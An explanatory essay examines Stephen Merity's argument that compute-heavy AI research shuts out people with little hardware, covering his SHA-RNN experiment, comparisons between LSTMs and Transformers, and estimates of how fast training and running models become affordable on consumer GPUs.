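# Stephen Merity on unequal access to compute, research by scale and open science

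## Merity's work and his argument in outline

Stephen Merity is an Australian machine-learning researcher, based in San Francisco, who argued between 2017 and 2019 that AI research had come to rely too heavily on expensive computing hardware. He thought this discouraged people who lacked such hardware and drew effort away from cheaper methods. He also held that expensive results soon become cheap to produce. That claim is in tension with his complaint, because a barrier that lasts only a year or so is a minor one.

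Merity studied information technology at the University of Sydney and computational science at Harvard. He was the lone engineer at Common Crawl, according to *Welcome to State of the Smerity*, the introduction to his online notebook. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes Common Crawl as a small nonprofit with a free archive of web data going back to 2008. Merity then became a senior research scientist at MetaMind, a startup that Salesforce bought and made into Salesforce Research. His datasets and models from those years include WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles on which hundreds of papers have tested language models. By February 2019 he was working independently. In a November 2020 note, *What is State of the Smerity*, he wrote that he had left a lucrative job and had not rushed into an equivalent one or raised large sums of money. On the forum Hacker News, where he posts as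 Smerity, he said his aim was to make advances in deep learning "usable by anyone".

### Compute, training and running

Compute is the amount of calculation a program performs, and also the hardware that performs it. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the number of basic operations a task needs, say ten million, to a distance, and the hardware to a vehicle that determines how long the trip takes. The usual hardware in AI is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that manufacturers first designed for drawing images and that suits neural networks because it does many small calculations at once. A cluster is a group of such machines working on one job. A student may own one GPU, while a large company can put thousands on a single model.

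A language model predicts the next token, which can be a word, a fragment of a word or a single character, from the tokens before it. During training, the model does this over a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its next predictions slightly better. Running the model with the finished parameters, also called inference, needs far less hardware than training.

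To learn whether an idea works, a researcher has to train a model with it, another without it, and usually several more with different settings, so the compute used for a paper can be many times what it took to train the one model it reports. Merity's argument is about this kind of work. Someone who downloads a finished model and runs it on a laptop can use the model but still can't repeat the work that produced it.

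### Four premises

Merity made his case in pieces, over a conference talk, two blog posts and a research paper. Put in order, it rests on four premises:

1. Exclusion. Research that depends on large compute discourages students and amateurs, who have little of it. Merity argued this in *Backing off towards simplicity*, a post of 3 November 2017.
2. Crowding out. Researchers and toolmakers gather around the method that is currently winning, and its rivals go without the improvements that might have made them competitive. This is a main theme of Merity's *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), a paper about a small language model that he trained on one GPU in about a day.
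3. Catching up. Work that takes a cluster one year takes a consumer machine the next. The 2019 paper states this and cites a post of 18 October 2018, "The compute and data moats are dead".
4. Openness. Shared data and code let outsiders contribute. The 2019 paper again comes nearest to a statement of it.

Merity wanted the field to put more of its effort into methods that one person can run, test and alter on their own machine.

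Merity argued less for openness than for his other premises, and mostly practised it instead. He released the code for the 2019 model and planned to rewrite it as a teaching tool. In his paper on the model, he also asked anyone with language skills, and any willing company, to help him build a successor to WikiText. He was a guest on the TWIML podcast's panel *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), which discussed how OpenAI had handled the release of GPT-2. The panel included both OpenAI staff and outspoken critics of the company's decision.

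### The 2017 post on baselines

*Backing off towards simplicity* began as a talk Merity gave at O'Reilly's AI conference in San Francisco and at the Data Institute's annual conference. It was about baselines, the simpler, established models against which researchers compare new ones. He opened with a claim he called controversial: most models in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks, are more powerful than their tasks require.

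Merity traced part of the trouble to a common recipe. Researchers enlarge a model until it overfits, meaning it memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Then they add regularisation, a family of techniques that limit this memorising. The recipe encourages people to add complexity without learning where it helps. Many also practise what he called kitchen sinking, throwing every available feature and design choice into a single model. The score may improve anyway because deep-learning models are resilient.

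A researcher can find out which component helped by doing an ablation, which means removing one component, retraining the model and measuring how far the score falls. A model with ten components needs ten more training runs. If each run takes an hour, they finish overnight, but if each takes a week, they occupy the machine for more than two months, and most people will be tempted to skip them. Kitchen-sink models need ablation most, but they are also the hardest to ablate because they are almost always slower to train than they need to be.

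Merity did not think intuition could fill the gap. He and his colleague James Bradbury had designed the QRNN, a fast relative of the LSTM, which was then the standard recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward). They expected it to improve speed but not quality. It matched the LSTM on two standard language-modelling tests in a fraction of the time, and Merity wrote that he was shocked by how well it worked. He also recalled that attention, a mechanism that lets a model look back at earlier positions and weigh them by relevance, had at first scored lower than simply making the network larger, so for some time people thought it unnecessary. He listed the Transformer, the attention-based architecture introduced that same year, among the recent designs that had upset old assumptions, though two years later it was the established design and he was writing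 against it.

Merity also worried about how models are compared. Authors tune their own model aggressively and leave the baseline alone, and they have a motive to do so, because improving the baseline may shrink the margin by which their model wins. Merity wrote that they often copy the baseline's figures from an earlier paper. Baselines also tend to come from teaching code, whose writers may have preferred clarity to performance. A new model can then win by a wide margin when much of the difference comes from tuning, and readers will conclude that its extra size was necessary. He also cited a result from outside machine learning, Frank McSherry's work in graph processing, the analysis of networks of linked items. A carefully written single-threaded program on McSherry's laptop outperformed a cluster with 128 processor cores and could handle some datasets that the cluster could not.

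Merity's argument about access follows from his argument about speed. Researchers make discoveries by trying many things quickly, and slow models take that ability away first from people with little hardware. Merity wrote that those without "an armada" of new GPUs become disillusioned, and he wanted the field to stay open to amateurs on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and to students at a "cash-strapped university". He did promise newcomers in the same post that they could still move the field forward and that raw compute did not guarantee that the "Goliaths" would beat them, so he was not claiming that such people cannot take part. He gave no figures on how many people had lost heart or left, so his 2017 argument about exclusion rests on his own experience of the field.

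He added that "just scale it" had almost never been the single solution in machine learning. His evidence was that a current model generally beats last year's model of comparable complexity and training time, so something other than size must be improving. This inference seems right, but scale could still be a large part of nearly every advance, so his evidence does not show that scale matters little.

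His four recommendations were these:

- Adopt a baseline and give it proper care.
- Keep it fast and well tuned, so that it can serve for rapid experiments.
- Move towards more complex models in deliberate, reasoned steps.
- Do not sacrifice speed without strong proof that the task demands it.

He also described the working routine. The researcher starts with a model that seems too simple and tunes its settings over many runs, which is practical because the model is fast. The researcher also tries several kinds of regularisation and works through the tedious details of data processing. Bugs are easier to find at this stage because a weak model cannot compensate for them. The next step is to add one component, measure the effect, and keep or discard it. A researcher who works this way knows how much each addition reduces speed or generality, and can do all of it on modest hardware.

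### The moats post and the 2019 paper

"The compute and data moats are dead" followed almost a year later, according to the date in *Articles*, the index of Merity's site. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. The 2019 paper restates the compute half of the idea in one sentence and cites the 2018 post in a footnote by its file name, "limited_compute". Merity wrote that what needs "a cluster to compute one year takes a consumer machine the next", and he called this a belief that was "so far holding".

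He reasoned that once people know a result is possible, they usually find far more efficient ways to reach it. The premise is therefore about algorithmic efficiency in training, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and has little to do with better chips. Merity said that if he truly believed the premise he should be willing to live by it, so he developed his model on a single GPU, with a second one for minor side experiments.

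In the same passage, Merity admitted that nobody can be certain the efficiency will arrive. He compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He thought much of the trend was an implicit goal that the research community sets and then works towards. If researchers gather around large models that few others can replicate, only such models will benefit from later improvements.

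He illustrated this with the history of computing. Mainframes were large central machines that institutions owned and many users shared. Minicomputers were smaller and cheaper, and Merity credited them with starting the move toward a computer for each person. He wrote that if minicomputers had faltered in the late twentieth century, people might now see small independent machines as an inevitable dead end. He argued that machine learning needed its own Moore's law, one that encouraged "a minicomputer future, not a mainframe one". The analogy does not establish that AI training can shrink as computers did, but it makes the fair point that a losing design looks doomed in hindsight partly because people stopped improving it.

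Merity had a practical reason to care about access to compute, because renting a cluster meant spending his own money. Friends suggested using free credits from cloud companies, but he rejected this as unsustainable, because a researcher who builds a project on donated credits can lose it when they run out. He worried about his morale as much as his experiments. He wanted "sustainable compute" through lasting partnerships with people or companies that shared his values and benefited from the work. His main GPU was a gift from its manufacturer, NVIDIA, but unlike credits it would not expire. He also expected that if he found a promising idea, he would be able to get the compute to scale it up, which was a safer expectation for a researcher with his record than for a student.

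Given this admission, crowding out and catching up no longer contradict each other. Catching up happens if enough people try to match compute-heavy results with less compute, and crowding out describes how they might stop trying. The title of the 2018 post reads like a report that the contest was over, whereas in the 2019 paper Merity treats the outcome as open and asks readers to help decide it. Some exclusion also remains. Even when a result can be matched on one GPU within a year, the person with one GPU gets there later than the person with a cluster, and in research the credit mostly goes to whoever is first.

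Merity's argument remains somewhat loose because he used "crowding out" for two things, a rush towards one architecture (the Transformer) and a rush towards large compute. Only the second could hinder catching up, since researchers could all work on Transformers and still reduce the compute these models need. Merity partly concedes this in his acknowledgements, where he commends the Adaptive Transformer as one of the few models of its family that reach strong results on a single GPU within hours. The argument's conditional form also makes it harder to test. If replications that need little compute appear, he was right about efficiency, but if they don't, he can say that the community did not try. Testing the argument therefore takes evidence of where the effort went as well as of how much compute the results took.

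### After 2019

Merity last made the argument publicly in an interview about his paper *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), which TWIML released on 12 December 2019. He said one of his motives for the paper was that Transformers dominated language research and were not the most accessible or trainable models for broad use. His list of his popular articles still includes the 2018 post, but his later writing is mostly about other subjects and mentions the argument's premises only in passing.

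In *Of the Ancient Romans and public infrastructure*, an essay on public works that he had begun by September 2020 and revised a year later, Merity remarked that graphics cards had accidentally put a supercomputer into every home, paid for by video games. Here cheaper hardware widens access to compute, a role he had given to cleverer methods in 2019. In *Python isn't just glue, it's an implicit JIT ecosystem*, from November 2024, he described fast routes through the programming language Python that countless earlier developers had paved. He was describing the pleasant side of crowding out, as someone who benefits from those developers' work.

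Smerity came closest to repeating this argument in October 2024, when he commented on Hacker News about a paper that had revived recurrent networks. He was pleased to see the work but annoyed by its citations, because his team had published nearly identical designs in 2016. He wrote that such networks were cheap to run and very fast, and that researchers had explored very few of the ways to compress them or fit them to hardware. He did not say who lacked the compute to explore more. In January 2025 he explained to another user of the forum how to download Common Crawl's data free of charge, without an account.

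## The SHA-RNN experiment and the claim that scale crowds out other methods

Merity backed his claim that scale crowds out other methods with a single experiment. Many of his friends in the field had told him to give up on the LSTM. He imagined a history in which nobody had published the Transformer. He then took an LSTM language model that he and his colleagues had built two years earlier and looked for ways to improve it that needed little compute. He named the result the Single Headed Attention RNN, or SHA-RNN.

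### How the model works

An LSTM carries two vectors from each step of a text to the next. The cell state serves as its memory, and the hidden state is also its output. At each step, the network uses the new input and the previous hidden state to compute three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The gates set how much old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the memory to output. Anything the model retains about a name it read 2,000 characters earlier has to last through 2,000 of these updates in a vector of fixed size.

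An attention head avoids this by keeping the earlier positions. It turns the current position into one vector, the query, and each earlier position into two, a key and a value. It compares the query with every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A Transformer uses many such heads and has no recurrence, so during training a GPU can process every position of a text at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish each position before starting the next.

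SHA-RNN keeps the LSTM and adds one head. For each character it does the following:

1. It looks up a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents the character.
2. It passes the vector through four layers. Each contains an LSTM of width 1,024 and a feed-forward part that Merity named the Boom layer.
3. In the second-to-last layer, the attention head also searches a memory of up to 5,000 earlier positions.
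4. A classifier turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next character.

An ordinary attention head multiplies its inputs by separate matrices to produce queries, keys and values. Merity kept only the query matrix and scaled each number in the keys and values separately, which takes almost no computation. His model also stores each memory once and never recomputes it, so a longer memory adds little work.

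The Boom layer has half as many weights as a standard feed-forward layer. The standard layer uses one matrix to expand a vector of length H to length 4H and another to bring it back to H. Each matrix has 4H² weights, for a total of 8H². Merity kept the first matrix but replaced the second with a step that cuts the long vector into four pieces of length H and adds them together. With H = 1024, this reduces the layer from 8,388,608 weights to 4,194,304. Over four layers it saves about 16.8 million weights, in a model with 52 million parameters. Most of the parameters outside the Boom layers are in the LSTMs, which have roughly 8.4 million weights each. The attention head adds only about one million.

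### Results on enwik8

Merity tested the model on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, including markup. He used the standard split of 90 million characters for training, 5 million for validation and 5 million for testing, and ran almost everything on one NVIDIA Titan V. He measured performance in bits per character (BPC), the average number of bits a model needs to encode each character. A compressor can use the model's predictions, so BPC converts into a file size. At 1.076 BPC, the 5 million test characters take 5,000,000 × 1.076 / 8 = 672,500 bytes, not counting the model itself.

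| Model | Attention heads | Parameters | Test BPC | Compressed test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-RNN without attention | 0 | 51M | 1.330 | 831 kB |
| Merity's earlier three-layer LSTM | 0 | 47M | 1.232 | 770 kB |
| Mogrifier LSTM | 0 | 48M | 1.146 | 716 kB |
| SHA-RNN, one head | 1 | 52M | 1.076 | 673 kB |
| SHA-RNN, one head per layer | 4 | 54M | 1.068 | 668 kB |
| Adaptive Transformer | 96 | 39M | 1.02 | 638 kB |
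| Sparse Transformer | 240 | 95M | 0.99 | 619 kB |

The first head shrinks the file by about 159 kB, and the other three together shrink it by 5 kB more. The extra heads also slow training. An epoch, one pass through the training text, took 30 minutes with one head and 67 minutes with four, so 25 epochs take 12.5 hours with one head and almost 28 hours with four. Some of that difference comes from batch size, because the smaller model left enough memory for Merity to process 16 sequences at a time instead of 8.

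Merity ran the one-head version the night before he submitted the paper. He withdrew an early draft's results on WikiText-103 after finding that he had not correctly compared different ways of splitting the text, so the evidence for SHA-RNN comes from one dataset.

### How much one head achieves

In Merity's comparison of three versions of the model, one attention head gave 97% of the gain from four, or (1.330 − 1.076) / (1.330 − 1.068). But the score of 1.330, for the version without attention, is suspect. Merity chose the settings for the four-head model and used them for the other two without tuning. They probably suited the version without attention badly, because it did worse than his older LSTM, which was smaller and also had no attention. In 2017 he had warned against neglecting baselines in this way.

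The Mogrifier LSTM, a stronger model without attention, is a better baseline. Measured from its score of 1.146, one head gives about 90% of the gain. This estimate is still rough because the Mogrifier is a different design, and the one-head model also ran on borrowed settings and might have improved with its own. But most of the benefit in this LSTM seems to have come with the first head.

The SHA-RNN's results with a single attention head don't show that a Transformer can manage with one. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, trained Transformers with one head and with eight, widening other layers so that the parameter counts matched. On a standard language-modelling test, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 29.9 with eight heads and 31.2 with one. That is an increase of a little over 1% in the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which training reduces. On translation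 the loss rose by nearly 7%. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, likewise found that the number of heads made little difference to language modelling at a fixed model size. These results give some independent support to Merity's suspicion that the field was using more heads than it needed, although Shazeer's translation result shows that the number of heads matters more for some tasks.

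Merity's case is weaker when SHA-RNN is compared with Transformers. It beat an early Transformer that had 44 million parameters and scored 1.11, and it came close to another that scored 1.06 with 235 million. This is decent evidence that people had dismissed the LSTM before finding out what it could do. But by the time Merity published, the Adaptive Transformer, which learns a separate attention span for each head, was a quarter smaller than SHA-RNN and compressed the test set by a further 35 kB. It also trained on a single GPU in hours, as Merity acknowledged. Someone with one GPU and an interest in this benchmark therefore had little reason to choose the LSTM.

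A reviewer from the VITAL lab, a university research group, complained bluntly that the paper's diagrams and formulas contained symbols Merity never explained, that its jokes made useful information hard to extract, and that it would have worked better as a blog post. Readers could fill the gaps from the code Merity had released, though he had described it as "a tad horrific". The reviewer also objected that the results were not really state of the art, which Merity had already said. The reviewer was more sympathetic to the wider argument, and accepted that following trends such as massive models can hinder research and harm researchers.

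### Tools, hardware and the paths not taken

Merity's argument about research history could hold even if SHA-RNN was second best. He asked what would have happened if someone had run the one-head experiment two years earlier, and if the field had spent its engineering effort on fast LSTMs. This kind of self-reinforcing lead is called path dependence.

Merity complained specifically about the lack of GPU kernels, the low-level programs that each carry out a particular operation when a GPU runs a neural network. NVIDIA supplied a fast kernel for the standard LSTM but had not released a new variant for a long time. Merity wanted one with layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range and had helped LSTMs in text compression, but no well-tuned version existed. He could have written one, but he reckoned that a custom recurrent network usually took as much work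 as a paper and often ended up slower. He therefore faced engineering obstacles as well as unfavourable research fashion, and wrote that fighting one of them was exhausting enough.

The following year, Hooker (2020) called the general problem the "hardware lottery". An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poor at multiplying large matrices, and deep learning gained wide acceptance only about two decades later, after people had repurposed graphics chips for it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Software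 mattered too, because LISP and Prolog, the favoured languages of early AI, suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker's history makes Merity's worry plausible, but she conceded that it is hard to test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The neglected idea in her main case also won eventually, so unsuitable hardware may delay an idea for a long time without defeating it permanently. The LSTM's trouble with GPUs is only partly bad luck, because chipmakers now get most of their extra speed by doing more calculations at once, which gives methods that can use parallel hardware an advantage over those that must wait for each step.

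### Whether LSTMs keep up at scale

Eight months before the SHA-RNN paper, Sutton (2019) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that because computation gets exponentially cheaper, the most effective methods in the long run are general ones that keep improving with more computation, while methods that encode human knowledge help at first and then stall. In chess and Go, large-scale search overtook programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and in speech recognition, statistical methods beat those built on human knowledge of words and sounds.

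Sutton criticized hand-built knowledge, and an LSTM contains hardly more of that than a Transformer does. Merity made a similar point in his paper, that the more inflexibly people define a model, the more likely they are to handicap it. The two disagree about how to choose a method. Merity judged an architecture by its results after a day on one GPU, while Sutton would give more weight to how much it improves with a thousand times the compute.

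Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power law, with each doubling of the parameters multiplying it by about 0.95. They also trained LSTMs on the same text, which predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of equal size but fell behind on later ones. One would expect this weakness from a fixed-size memory. Merity's attention head was meant to repair it, but the LSTMs in this comparison had no such head.

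Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap changes with compute. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and single-layer LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate for both. They then fitted a curve to the best results of each family:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is the estimated part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant for each model family. The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute lowers the loss, and it was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. These exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute budget roughly doubles its disadvantage. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance,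 and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to typical 2017 budgets gives a ratio of about 77.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency, out of 3,360-fold for all the advances they considered. Merity's one-head run took about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, or some 18,000 times less than that budget. The size of the extrapolated gain is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction moves the total gain to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even if the curve stays fixed at a measured point. It is more certain that the gain grows with compute, which agrees with Sutton.

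Hardware speed can't explain these gaps directly. Kaplan and colleagues compared models by parameters and Gundlach and colleagues by operations, so neither comparison counted the Transformer's speed on a GPU. Differences in tuning might explain part of the gaps. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and noted that the field had needed years to work out how to scale Transformers. They allowed that a similar effort might improve the LSTM's curve. The evidence against the LSTM may therefore reflect some crowding out, though it would have to be severe to account for the whole difference.

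Their LSTM also had no attention, and it learned from spans of only 32 tokens at a time, which may have limited its performance. They did not test later variants such as the Mogrifier, or an LSTM with an attention head. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the LSTM as Merity's friends knew it, but less clear evidence against one with an attention head.

The same study raises a problem for Merity's advice to experiment quickly on small models. If a method's advantage grows with compute, a small test will understate it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods could perform worse than alternatives at small scale but better at large scale, and a researcher with one GPU would discard those. But their own study used fairly little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs of the same generation as Merity's, which suggests that a small team can sometimes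 find out how a method scales by training a series of small models and comparing their scaling curves.

### Shared heads and the return of recurrence

Two features of SHA-RNN, efficient attention and recurrent layers, are now common in large language models. There is no good evidence that SHA-RNN made them common.

The economical attention has an earlier source in a paper by Shazeer, which appeared on 7 November 2019 and which Merity cited. Shazeer kept many query heads but had them share a single set of keys and values. A model that is generating text has to reload the keys and values for every new token, so sharing them greatly reduces memory traffic. In Shazeer's translation test, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, not counting the time to read the source sentence. On the language-modelling test, perplexity rose only from 29.9 to 30.2. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and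 colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed a compromise in which each small group of query heads shares its own keys and values. They also showed how to convert a trained model to shared heads with 5% of its original training compute.

In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Sebastian Raschka tallied the designs of 101 language models, nearly all recent. Sixty-five used shared or grouped heads of this kind, and three used the classic design, in which each head has its own keys and values. The field did decide that it had been spending too much on attention machinery, but mainly because of the cost of running models, whereas Merity objected to the cost of training them.

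Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* dates the revival of recurrent models to December 2023, when Mamba and Striped Hyena led researchers to ask whether they needed full attention. Many of the newer designs use linear attention, which combines all earlier keys and values into one fixed-size matrix and updates that matrix at each token. This makes it a recurrent network, but its updates are simpler than an LSTM's, so a GPU can compute them for many positions in parallel during training. Merity's QRNN had already made much of a recurrent network's computation parallel in 2016.

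A memory of fixed size can still hold only a limited amount, so most of these models are hybrids that keep some ordinary attention. *FG²-GDN (2026)*, for example, describes one with three linear-attention layers for every attention layer. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, reported that their hybrid outperformed full attention in fair comparisons on short and long texts. Their company, Moonshot, then used the design in Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers are recurrent in this sense and 24 are attention layers. The November 2026 version, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 recurrent layers.

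Raschka counts 22 models with recurrent layers of some kind among 101, and only one of those 22, a descendant of the LSTM, uses no attention. Many models are not hybrids. For example, Raschka describes MiniMax M2 in *Blog and Notes* as a model with full attention.

*Who Asks, Who Answers (2026)* reports that the linear-attention layers in a hybrid help to build the query, which the ordinary attention layers then use to look things up. Merity's LSTM layers prepared the query for his single attention head in much the same way. The similarity gives some support to his view that researchers had left recurrent models too early. It gives less support to the LSTM itself, since recurrence returned only after people had redesigned it to suit GPUs and combined it with much more attention than a single head. Moonshot's redesign also required far more computing power than a desktop machine has, and the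 company tried it at 48 billion parameters before building K3.

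## Whether cheap hardware catches up, and who is shut out

Merity's rule that a consumer machine can soon do a cluster's work covers three claims. A person with one GPU might train a model that matches an old result, run a model about as good as last year's best, or compete with the best models of the day. Merity was arguing mainly about training models, but the rule has held up best for running them.

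### Training a model to match an old result

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown measured how quickly the computation needed to match AlexNet fell. AlexNet is the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later designs from scratch until each matched its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted the operations. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and did half as many operations per pass.

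A 44-fold fall in seven years means that the compute needed halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there.

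Compute requirements fell faster in language. On a standard translation test, the Transformer matched an LSTM system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. This is awkward for Merity's argument, because the architecture he blamed for crowding out its rivals is also one of the best examples of how cheap hardware can catch up.

Meanwhile the compute used in the largest training runs was growing much faster than the compute needed for old results was falling. Five months before Merity's post on moats, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is a factor of 2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5 a year. The compute needed to train an AlexNet-level classifier fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year. So Merity could truthfully say that old results were getting cheaper to reproduce even while students fell further behind the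 largest runs.

Both rates have changed since then. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a nonprofit research institute, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency have gone up, but they disagree wildly:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year.
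- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put about 200 models on a single scale of capability and arrived at a factor of six.
- Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and guessed ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

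Better hardware also helps the person with one machine. AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch's dashboard. If consumer cards improve at the same pace, multiplying each efficiency estimate by 1.49 gives the number of GPUs that one machine of the same price could match a year later.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | GPUs that one machine replaces after a year | Wait until one machine replaces 64 GPUs |
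|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 1.7× | 2.5 | 4.5 years |
| Study of 231 language models | 2.7× | 4 | 3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 9 | 1.9 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 15 | 1.5 years |
| MIRI | 60× | 89 | 11 months |

The one-year rule is therefore about right for a small cluster of roughly four to fifteen GPUs, but too optimistic for a large one unless the highest estimate is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six for efficiency, which would mean three to nine GPUs.

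A lone researcher may gain less than these averages. At the smallest scales that Gundlach and colleagues considered, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20 in ten years, less than the factor of 32 they credit to Moore's law. Ho also suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better data, including text that other models wrote, and from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the original's capabilities for 3% of its training compute, but somebody had to train the original first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy a result, but it does little to help a researcher find out whether a different method could have produced it.

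### GPT-2 for $73

A reproduction is easier to trust than a curve fitted to other people's models, and Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, on a good one made with his training program nanochat. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy passed GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after 3.04 hours of training on one rented machine with eight H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The run cost about $73. In March a contributor switched datasets and cut the time to about two hours.

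The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of that. If chips contributed a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, better methods and data contributed 1.7 to 1.9, which is much closer to the old AlexNet rate than to the newer estimates. One model and one set of tests can't settle the rate, but they suggest caution about the higher figures for small models.

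Taken literally, the reproduction counts against Merity, because it came after seven years and eight H100s are not a consumer machine. But many students can afford $73, and the job takes about 24 GPU-hours, so one rented H100 could probably finish it in about a day. The ten extra runs of a ten-component ablation would cost about $730. People can now afford to do the experiments Merity wanted on a model that only a well-funded laboratory could train when he wrote his paper.

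The reproduction also fits his explanation of why costs fall. Many of nanochat's improvements came from modded-nanogpt, a public project to train a small GPT-2 quickly. In an earlier contest, DawnBench, entrants cut the cost of reaching a set accuracy in image classification from $2,323 to $12.60 within a year. Hernandez and Brown admitted that all the tasks they measured had attracted heavy investment and shown obvious progress. Costs fall quickly when people compete to reproduce a result cheaply, but there is much less evidence about results that nobody has targeted.

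### Running last year's quality at home

In 2025, Epoch AI tested the claim about running models, using data up to August of that year. Its researchers estimated the largest model that fits entirely in the memory of a top gaming card. They assumed about half a byte per parameter, which requires rounding the parameters heavily, plus working memory for 8,000 tokens of text. By this estimate, an RTX 4090 holds about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, holds about 40 billion. They collected scores for the best open-weight models below the limit and for the best models of any kind, fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time, and measured the average distance between the lines.

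| Measure | Average lag of the single-GPU models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, users' preferences between models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

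Epoch's researchers warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The result from users' preferences also suggests a longer lag. Reasoning models also need more memory. They can write 20,000 tokens before they finish, and the working memory for that many takes about 15 gibibytes instead of 6.6. By Epoch's formula, this cuts the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

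*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) has results up to May 2026, though for a more expensive machine, the top MacBook Pro. The laptop had 128 GB of memory in both 2024 and 2026, four times as much as the gaming card. Over those two years, the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The article doesn't give a lag behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that open-weight models of any size trailed closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, so a model small enough for one gaming card presumably trails by more.

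People who don't own a good GPU can pay to use a model on someone else's, and that has become cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling five- to tenfold a year.

So a year is a fair, perhaps slightly pessimistic, estimate for running models at home. But home users did nothing to shorten the lag. LG, Alibaba and other companies trained these models on clusters and gave them away. Epoch's researchers attribute the short lag partly to distillation and partly to open-weight developers increasing their training compute about as fast as their closed rivals. If those companies stopped spending on training or stopped releasing their models, the lag would grow, however clever people with one GPU became.

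### Competing with the largest laboratories

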